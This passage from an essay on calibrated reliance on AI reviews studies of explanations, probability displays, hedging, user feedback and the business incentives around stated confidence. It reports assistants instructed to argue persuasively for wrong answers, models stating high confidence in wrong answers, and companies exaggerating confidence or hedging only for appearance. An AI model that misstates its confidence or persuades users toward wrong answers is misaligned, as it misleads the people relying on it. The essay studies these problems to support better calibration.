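Seeing an AI's probabilities might help readers more than seeing an explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 100 students, who each solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Four groups of 20 saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong. When the AI was wrong, students who also saw a fluent explanation chose the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option.

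In counts, that is 13 and 30 of the 80 wrong answers each group saw. The groups were small, and the differences among the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055). The experiment also didn't compare two ways of presenting one model's confidence, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a small vision network. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was originally called "The Persuasion Paradox", and Cohen and colleagues toned down its conclusions in August.

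The result reversed when 80 students answered logic questions from a law school admission test with help from GPT-5. Students who saw explanations recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors and answered 72.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 35.0% and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. Checking a verbal argument against the text of a question is easier than checking a verbal account of a visual pattern. GPT-5 also often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities were a poor indicator of error.

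Explanations can also increase trust without improving decisions. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance mainly when the prediction was wrong.

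Another option is to tell people how accurate the AI has been. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had 272 people judge whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000. The AI was a conventional statistical model, not a language model, and was right in 80% of the cases. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Average score |
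|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The 80% figure was true, but like Model A's constant "60%", it didn't show which predictions to doubt. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* similarly found that how accurate researchers said an AI was made no significant difference to how well people matched faces with its help.

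In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for doctors from the same 272 participants. They recommend showing the AI's performance on similar past cases, which they describe as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results support this only weakly. Confidence scores helped about as much, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they followed confident mistakes. Both kinds of information helped on average, but they also made people more likely to follow those mistakes than seeing only the prediction did.

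### Do users penalize confident mistakes?

People hold confident speakers accountable for their mistakes, and they can do the same with an AI if they learn of the mistakes quickly. In further experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people answered 50 questions with Marvin's help. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and saw the result each time. When all the right answers were worded confidently and all the wrong ones were hedged, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

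Another group saw five confident mistakes among the first 20 questions. They made the right choice in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, although Marvin's wording was reliable from then on. A third group, which instead saw five right answers with needless hedges, made the right choice in 66% of the first 20 rounds and 98% of the rest. Each group had only 25 people, but the contrast suggests that users recover from too much hedging more easily than from too much confidence. After the confident mistakes, people became less sure what any of Marvin's wording meant, and they relied on hedged answers more often than people who had seen only Marvin's opening words (9% compared with 3%), although every hedged answer was wrong.

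The penalty for being wrong can disappear when people get no feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant instructed to argue for particular answers, so that it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive.

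Even with feedback, people could be slow to withdraw their trust. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure about. An assistant that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded 61% of participants. They knew it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate misdirection as about equally likely explanations. Users like these couldn't single out a company that exaggerates on purpose for punishment.

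These assistants argued for their answers and didn't state probabilities, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of confident wording. But they do show that an unreliable source may lose little by being wrong when nobody reveals the right answer, which is common when people ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

By contrast, readers can dislike hedging without receiving any feedback. Kim and colleagues' participants were less keen to use the system with personal hedges, even though it left them better informed. The human comparisons used to train reward models show a smaller effect in the same direction, with hedges in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of preferred ones.

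### How readers shape what companies write

These responses affect whether a company benefits from including hedges. Suppose it gains 1 when a user relies on an answer, and loses $L$ if the user relies on it and it is wrong. A hedge lowers the chance of reliance by $\delta$ and also costs the company $k$, because some users find hedges annoying. If the answer has a chance $w$ of being wrong, adding the hedge changes the company's average profit by:

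$$\delta\,(wL - 1) - k$$

The hedge is worth including only if:

$$L > \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being wrong and the loss from annoying people with a hedge is 0.1. If the hedge cuts reliance by 80 percentage points, roughly as Marvin's did, the company should include it when the loss from a mistake is more than 2.25. If the hedge cuts reliance by only 2 points, the loss from a mistake has to be more than 12. If readers ignore hedges completely, no loss is large enough to justify including one, because it would annoy some people without protecting anyone.

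A company that wanted to look careful without losing business might also choose impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." In Kim and colleagues' study, that wording didn't make people less willing to use the system, but it also didn't significantly change how often they agreed with it.

Fear of liability has the opposite effect and encourages companies to hedge everything. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If it hedges those 20 and five right answers, a hedged answer has an 80% chance of being wrong. If it hedges the 20 wrong answers and 30 right ones, the chance falls to 40%. If it hedges all 100, the chance is 20%, which is the chatbot's overall error rate. A user who checks answers only when the risk of error is at least 30% would check the hedged answers in the first two cases but not in the third. The company then has little reason to choose its hedges carefully,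 and the result is a babbling equilibrium.

It is unclear how fast this happens with real chatbots. Kim and colleagues' participants saw at most four hedges each, and people who see a warning on every answer for months may react quite differently.

### Programs as readers

Many readers of a model's output are programs. A customer-service system might send an answer automatically if the model states at least 90% confidence, and otherwise pass the question to an employee or a more expensive model. A program isn't annoyed by hedges or impressed by long explanations, and it can keep a record of every answer that someone later checks.

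A program that logs a model's stated confidence and whether each answer was right can correct for exaggeration. If 720 of 1,000 answers given with "90%" confidence were right, the program can treat the next "90%" as 72%. Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and acting on a wrong one costs $10. The program should then skip the check only when the chance of being right is above 90%. A literal 90% would be exactly at that threshold, but at 72% the expected loss from skipping the check is $2.80, so the program should pay for it.

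An occasional user who has seen only ten such answers can't estimate the correction reliably, and a one-time reader can't estimate it at all.

Correction also changes the developer's incentives. If a new version writes "95%" where the old one wrote "90%", a program with a fixed threshold accepts more answers. A program that keeps updating its correction from a log of past answers soon goes back to accepting about as many as before, so the developer benefits from exaggeration only until the log includes enough answers from the new version. A one-time reader has no such log to correct with.

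But if employees check only the answers below 90%, the log won't show how often the answers above 90% are wrong. The program also has to send employees a random sample of the answers it would have accepted.

Correction improves calibration but not discrimination between right and wrong answers, so a program that allows very few errors must still reject many right answers, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

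Hedges that models add without being asked are even less useful to a program. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, and the wording distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. A program that rejected every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40.2%.

With better probabilities, a threshold for accepting the AI's answer can make people and AI more accurate together. Cohen and colleagues used the visual-puzzle answers to calculate the effect of a program that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough above the next one, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The gain came from overruling students who had rejected good advice,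 since the program would have used 95.0% of the AI's right answers and the students used 75.8%. The program would have recovered from slightly fewer of the AI's errors (31.2% compared with 37.5%). Cohen and colleagues didn't test the rule on new participants.

A program can also give its correction to a person. The software behind Behzad and colleagues' figures for similar people grouped past cases by where the AI tended to make mistakes. A participant might see that the AI had been right on 82.5% of similar cases, a figure they could not have worked out from their own experience with it. A chatbot company could similarly show how often past answers on a subject were right at the same stated confidence. Users would then have to trust the company's record instead of the model's number, but an outside auditor could check that record.
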